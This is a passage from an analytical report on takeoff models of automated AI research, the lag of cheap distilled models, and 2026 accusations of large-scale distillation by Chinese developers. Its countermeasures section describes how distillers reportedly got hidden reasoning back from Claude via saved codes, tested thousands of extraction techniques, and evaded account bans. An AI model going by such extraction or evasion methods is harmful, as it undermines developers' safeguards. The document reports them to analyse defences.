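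In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, they speed up at least as sharply as in the project's earlier AI 2027 model, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a month, five would take 7.4 months in the median case and 2.8 months in the earlier model. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than this, because coding and computing power also improve.

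The AI Futures Project criticizes Davidson and Houlden for converting every improvement into extra parallel workers, which it considers a less natural unit than research taste. This matters for cheap models because, if taste is a separate input, ten more copies of a good coder do not make up for poor choices of experiments. But in the AI Futures Model, coding skill and research taste both improve with the effective compute behind the developer's AI, so the model doesn't pair an expensive planner with cheap workers either.

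The project has revised the model and its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their takeoff model to include the time needed to train the leading AI model, since a better algorithm helps only after the developer has trained a model with it. This made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower. The lag applies to the frontier model itself, and a model distilled from it would arrive even later.

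Lifland also raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, from 3.7 times to 4. By that estimate, a planner with median taste would get a quarter as much from the same experiments as one with top taste. He drew on an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste questions with checkable answers. But Opus 5 was at best modestly better than guessing on Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals, so the measured quality of frontier taste depends heavily on the test.

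The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The model's earlier forecasts evidently underestimated near-term progress, which is a reason to trust its structure more than its exact percentages.

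### How long a cheap model takes to catch up

OpenAI's July 2026 models allow a rough estimate of the lag within one company. GPT-5.6 Luna, released on 9 July, scored 41.9 on the RSI index, compared with 41.7 for GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. GPT-5.5 was available by 2 May, when the news digest *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026) described its results, so the lag was at least about ten weeks.

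Luna cost $6 per million output tokens at launch. OpenAI described Terra, at $15, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost, which implies that GPT-5.5, the old flagship, cost $30. So Luna matched GPT-5.5's index score at a fifth of the price. OpenAI's individual tests are less favorable to Luna.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Research debugging | 50 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
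| KernelGen 1P | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 |
| NanoGPT | 2.65 | 1.66 | 14.5 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 |

Luna had caught up with GPT-5.5 in debugging but still scored about a quarter lower on KernelGen and PostTrainBench Lite, and more than a third lower on NanoGPT. At finding details in long texts, it scored 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. Terra beat GPT-5.5 on every test in the table. After ten weeks, then, a model at half of GPT-5.5's price could match all of its measured research skills, but a model at a fifth of the price could not.

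The next generation shows the same unevenness. GPT-6 Luna, released 11 weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, matched it on an internal test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*. But on research debugging, Luna scored far below Sol and slightly below its own predecessor. For debugging, the lag between OpenAI's flagship and its cheapest model was therefore longer than 11 weeks.

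Older evidence suggests a longer lag. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4's ability became about 20 times cheaper per year, which implies that a fivefold price cut takes over six months. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computing needed to run image recognition halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. At that rate, a fivefold cut in computing would take almost three years.

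Three months is therefore reasonable for an illustration, though probably too short for the hardest research skills. Prices are also an imperfect guide to running costs. Franzen reports that OpenAI attributed its September price cuts to better caching and inference. Such improvements can make frontier models cheaper too, so they don't necessarily increase the number of copies of a cheap model that can run for the cost of one frontier copy.

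### An illustration with a three-month lag

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a cheap model is made from the frontier model of τ years ago. It allows k times as many copies as that older model, and each copy loses a fraction δ of its value. The labor it supplies is

cheap labor = k × (1 − δ) × S(t − τ)

where S(t − τ) is the level of software τ years ago. If software grows by a factor of G each year, then

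cheap labor ÷ frontier labor = k × (1 − δ) × G^(−τ)

We can estimate k at 5 from Luna's price and δ at about 0.25 from its results on KernelGen and PostTrainBench Lite. The lag in the table is three months.

| Growth of software in a year | Old software as a share of current | Cheap labor relative to frontier labor |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 56% | 2.1 times |
| 16-fold (Davidson and Houlden's recent rate) | 50% | 1.9 times |
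| 100-fold | 32% | 1.2 times |
| 256-fold (twice as fast) | 25% | 0.94 times |
| 4-billion-fold (eight times as fast) | 0.4% | 0.015 times |

If software improves at the recent rate, the cheap model supplies almost twice as much labor as the frontier model for the same money. If software improves twice as fast, this advantage disappears. At eight times the recent rate, software doubles eight times during the lag, which leaves the cheap model far out of date. It would have to follow the frontier model within about three weeks to supply as much labor for the same money.

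The lag matters for takeoff only if the huge workforce in Davidson and Houlden's scenario has to run on cheap models, because a developer that could afford enough frontier copies would switch back to them. Suppose it does, and that the cheap models supply the full workforce at the start but always depend on software from three months earlier. With the median settings and software doubling every three months beforehand, the equations give the following results.

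| | No lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Software doublings in the first year | about 25 | about 18 |
| Equivalent years of overall AI progress | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The pace starts at eight times the recent rate in both cases. With the lag, it falls to about four times within three months and stays near there for the rest of the year. It falls because improvements get harder to find during those first months, while the research is still done by models designed before the takeoff began. The slowdown is limited because a three-month-old model is less out of date when progress is slower.

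Like Davidson and Houlden's model, the illustration assumes that a model's ability and the number of copies running can substitute for each other. It therefore overstates how much labor a cheap model contributes when that model cannot do some necessary part of the research.

### Whether the lag shrinks as research speeds up

Assuming a fixed lag is pessimistic, because making a cheap model is itself AI research, which automation should speed up. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol already ran much of Luna's post-training, and Alibaba's results show that on-policy distillation can be quick.

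If the lag shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, the distilled model stays the same number of doublings behind. A lag of one doubling then halves the value of its labor, however fast progress is. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, halving labor slows progress by only 19% and doesn't change whether progress accelerates. They make a similar assumption about training runs in their retraining variant, which is partly why retraining has so little effect there.

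The lag still reduces the cheap model's labor if it shrinks more slowly than progress speeds up. Suppose the lag shrinks by the square root of the speedup, so that progress eight times as fast cuts it from three months to about one. Software then doubles 2.8 times during the lag, which means it was at 14% of its current level when the lag began. With Luna's k and δ, the cheap model supplies about half as much labor as the frontier model.

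Some steps may be hard to automate. Distillation can't start until the teacher model exists, and the student then needs training and testing. Training on long-horizon tasks takes time because the student has to run real experiments, which compete with other research for the same chips.

OpenAI's releases show that making a cheaper model can take much less time than making one that matches the flagship. OpenAI released Luna on the same day as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna within weeks of Astra, but the cheaper models were well behind their flagships on research tests. Producing cheaper models faster would not remove the time needed to catch up, which comes from limits on what a model can learn and run at a low price. There is no sign yet that this part of the lag is shrinking, although two generations are too few to show a trend.

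### Which forecasts would change

A fixed lag mainly reduces the chance of extremely fast progress. Davidson and Houlden's 18% chance of ten years' progress in one year would fall, because software improves fastest in the simulations that reach ten years, so a workforce of distilled models goes out of date soonest in them. The four-month figures would also fall. In the illustration, the lag cuts the number of doublings in the first four months from about 12 to about 7. The 57% chance of three years' progress in one year would drop too, since the median case only just reaches three years without a lag.

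Neither a fixed lag nor a constant loss would change whether progress accelerates in the long run. A constant loss reduces labor by the same proportion at every level of software, so it does not change r. Without a ceiling, software in Davidson and Houlden's equations becomes infinite within a finite time when r is above 1. A fixed lag prevents this because the software that will supply the workforce for the next three months already exists. Progress can still accelerate, but less sharply.

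A loss that grows as the frontier advances would be more serious. Suppose cheap labor rises with S^θ, where θ is less than 1. Then a tenfold improvement in frontier software brings less than ten times the labor, and progress accelerates only if θ × r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden draw r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives these probabilities:

| θ | Extra labor from a tenfold software gain | Chance that progress initially accelerates |
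|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 58% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 48% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 27% |

This change is also the one most likely to alter Eth and Davidson's conclusion, and the evidence on it is mixed. Between July and September, OpenAI's cheaper models fell further behind the flagship on research debugging but also became much cheaper relative to it. A developer could afford many more copies, so total labor may still have kept up.

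The AI Futures Project's date for AI that can replace the best human researchers should hardly change. The November forecast relies mostly on METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, and the milestone depends on the best model a developer has. Cheap distilled models could bring fully automated coding forward a little by making coding labor more plentiful. They would help less with the second stage, which requires better research taste.

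After that milestone, the effect depends on which model chooses the experiments. If the frontier model chooses them and cheap models write the code, a lag in the cheap models slows research only slightly, because coding is no longer the main limit. The 38% chance that doublings speed up through taste alone would stay about the same. If cheap models also choose the experiments, that chance falls whenever their taste improves more slowly than the frontier model's. Choosing experiments takes far fewer tokens than carrying them out, so a developer has little reason to use a cheap model for it.

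## What distillation gives a developer who is behind

A developer with a frontier model can have it choose the experiments and leave much of the remaining work to cheaper models. A developer without one can get some of that ability through a rival's public service, either by paying to use the rival's model as a researcher or by training its own model on that model's outputs.

A developer who is behind distills to make its model more capable, whereas a leader usually wants a cheaper one. The follower's student model may therefore be as large as its teacher.

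### What a public service reveals

A customer of a public AI service receives text, such as answers, code and the commands an agent ran, which is enough for training on worked solutions. The customer usually does not get the model's token probabilities, which the usual form of on-policy distillation requires. Leading companies also hide their models' full reasoning, often showing only a summary, and keep some models off the public service.

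A follower can partly make up for the missing probabilities by having the leader's model grade its student model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of giving Claude scoring guides so that Claude's grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. One grade for a whole attempt carries less information than a score for every token, but it reflects the student's own mistakes.

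The leader's model can also write practice tasks and the tests that check them. These stay useful after the follower loses access to that model, because the student can keep training on the tasks until it solves them all.

Developers who are behind reportedly want skills that overlap with those used in AI research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes requests from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, that covered software engineering, kernels and long-horizon tasks. Records of such work could teach a student model to trace a bug or keep a long job on course. They are a poorer source of research judgement, which small models hardly learned by imitation in the experiments described earlier.

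Some developers who were behind also used the leader's model to do research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model architecture, while SenseTime, another Chinese company, used it to launch and monitor training runs. This requires no distillation, but developers lose the help when they lose access to the model.

### What the leading companies reported in 2026

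Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a February memo to US lawmakers, accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* says that Google reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini the same week but did not name anyone.

Anthropic gave the most detail. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and says Chinese companies got around this through resellers that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges (each a request and its reply) that Anthropic attributed to each company.

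| Company | February statement | September statement |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
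| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The periods differ, so the two columns do not measure growth. The counts also include exchanges that never became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

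Even 2% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be more than the two million prompts in Thinking Machines Lab's extrapolation for competition mathematics. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it does not publish the results.

In September, the US government made similar accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. On 30 September, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a distillation campaign that bypassed its encryption. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass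 used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

When TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, none of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly or answered requests for comment. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China's government later threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence of distillation and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty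 Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, which consists of network addresses and account records held by the accused companies' competitors. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports, a policy it already supported. Still, several accusers describe similar methods in detail, so large-scale copying probably happened.

It is far less clear how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The advisory's details also need care, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was public until later in 2025. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so data from Fable 5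 could have been used only in the late stages of K3's training.

### How far behind the followers are

The best public measure of how far developers trail the frontier is the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

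The lag depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025.

Other measures give longer lags. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its own general index. In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate for Epoch AI, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

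Public benchmarks may make developers who are behind look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, whether or not they copy a rival.

A lag in months can also be expressed as a difference in the length of task a model can complete:

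closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. By these estimates, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the open one can manage tasks of about seven hours.

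Nobody has published an estimate of the lag in months for AI research itself, but Prime Intellect's multi-day speedrun gives some idea of it. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap to the human record, nearly as much as Claude Opus 5 but only 64% as much as Fable 5. K3 came much closer to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, where it scored 57 points, or 95% of Fable 5's 60, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

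Kimi K3 was also unusually good for an open-weight model. GLM 5.2 closed 20.3% of the gap, DeepSeek V4 Pro closed 12.3%, and GLM 5.3 never achieved a valid improvement. The experiments were noisy, but they suggest that a model three months behind on a general index can be much further behind in long research.

A small gap does not show that a developer copied its model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known ingredients, including data, algorithms and training environments. Moonshot also developed a new way for a model's later layers to draw on earlier ones, which matched a standard design with 20% less training compute.

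The reported amount of copying does not closely match research ability either. Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot over the same three months, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max closed 24.6% of the speedrun gap, less than half as much as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The comparison is rough because Anthropic says the copied data went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 and does not mention 3.8.

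### Whether a follower could automate research soon after the leader

If a leader released a model that could automate most AI research, and followers matched it as quickly as they match today's models, they could have a similar model within three to seven months. They could start automating research sooner by renting the leader's model, as Alibaba and SenseTime reportedly did. Much of the work is engineering, which a model can learn from records of finished tasks. Kimi K3's result shows that a follower's model can already run experiments for days and make real progress, whether or not it gained that skill through distillation.

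But a leader might not release that model. Raschka warns that companies may have reached each score earlier with private models, so the public lag leaves out part of the distance:

lag behind the leader's best model = time it stays internal + lag after its release

If a leader keeps its best model internal for two months and a follower matches it three months after release, the follower is five months behind. If automated research made the leader's software progress eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, those five months would equal 40 months of progress at the old rate. The leader could also release only a model that is cheaper to run, made from its internal one, so the follower would be distilling from a weaker model.

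Even with an identical model, a follower with fewer chips would do less research. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a rough idea. Suppose the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute for running researchers and a fifth of its compute for experiments. With their median values,

follower's research input ÷ leader's = (1/5)^0.3 × (1/5)^0.5 = 0.28

The exponent is 0.3 for the number of copies and 0.5 for experiment compute. A follower with, for example, one-fifth of the leader's copies and experiment compute would get 28% as much research input, and most of the shortfall would come from having less experiment compute. Renting the leader's model would supply more copies but no chips for experiments.

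A developer that relies on answers copied from a leader's model depends on the leader for new ones. Anthropic released a new Claude model in early 2026 while MiniMax was collecting data. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the leader keeps its next model internal, a student model trained only to imitate has nothing better to copy.

After distillation, a follower can still improve its model through reinforcement learning on tasks with reliable tests, or by training it on the results of its own experiments. Either method can make the model better than its teacher. The follower's progress would then depend on its own research and supply of chips. Distillation can therefore give a follower a good starting point for automated research, but it is unlikely to keep the follower close to a leader that is speeding up in private.

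### Countermeasures and how well they have worked

Claude's full reasoning is hidden from users. They get a summary, along with a code that lets Anthropic's service look up the full version in later requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the codes back into the full reasoning. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

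Anthropic responded in Fable 5.1 by preventing new accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning. This inconveniences developers whose software edits an agent's history, and hidden reasoning makes it harder for any customer to find out why an agent went wrong. Anthropic says summaries make copied records less useful for training but does not say by how much. Training one student model on full reasoning and another on summaries of the same reasoning would measure the difference.

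OpenAI looks for users who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of training data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Anthropic bans linked groups of accounts and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. But when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Account checks also can't stop a company from buying saved conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime reportedly did.

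Stricter checks wrongly flag more legitimate customers, some of whom do AI research. If one account in a thousand belonged to a distiller, and a detector caught 90% of distillers but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 11 legitimate accounts for every distiller it caught.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If the suspicion is wrong, this could harm the customer more than a ban would, because the customer would not know that the answers had been changed. Followers can check the quality of their data, and the agencies say that some already have systems for detecting such defenses. The agencies present no evidence that altered answers weaken a student model.

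**Blocking particular skills.** Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, but Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less well protected. This is some of the clearest evidence that a safeguard changed a distiller's behavior, but it also shows that one company's defenses can redirect the copying. Anthropic later warned that the resulting model, GLM-5.3, rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Similar safeguards would be hard to use for AI research, because ordinary customers pay for help with debugging and writing training code.

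Delaying or restricting a model's release is the most reliable defense against distillation, because a follower cannot train on answers it never receives. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. But the leader gives up sales, and outside researchers have less opportunity to find the model's faults. Holding models back would also widen the gap between what the leader can do and what the public knows about.

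US officials have threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. Anthropic favors chip export controls, arguing that they limit both ordinary training and copying at scale. Sanctions and controls could provoke retaliation, and they depend on attributing the copying to the right company. A ban on open-weight models would go further, but it would also take useful models away from people who had no part in the copying. The US government considered a ban in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

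If these countermeasures were slowing followers down, their lag should be growing. The general estimates show no sign of that. Epoch AI's average was four months in May, and Raschka's figure was three months in December. This is weak evidence that the countermeasures have failed, because the two estimates use different indexes and followers may also have become better at their own research. But it suggests that none of the countermeasures has made a large difference yet.
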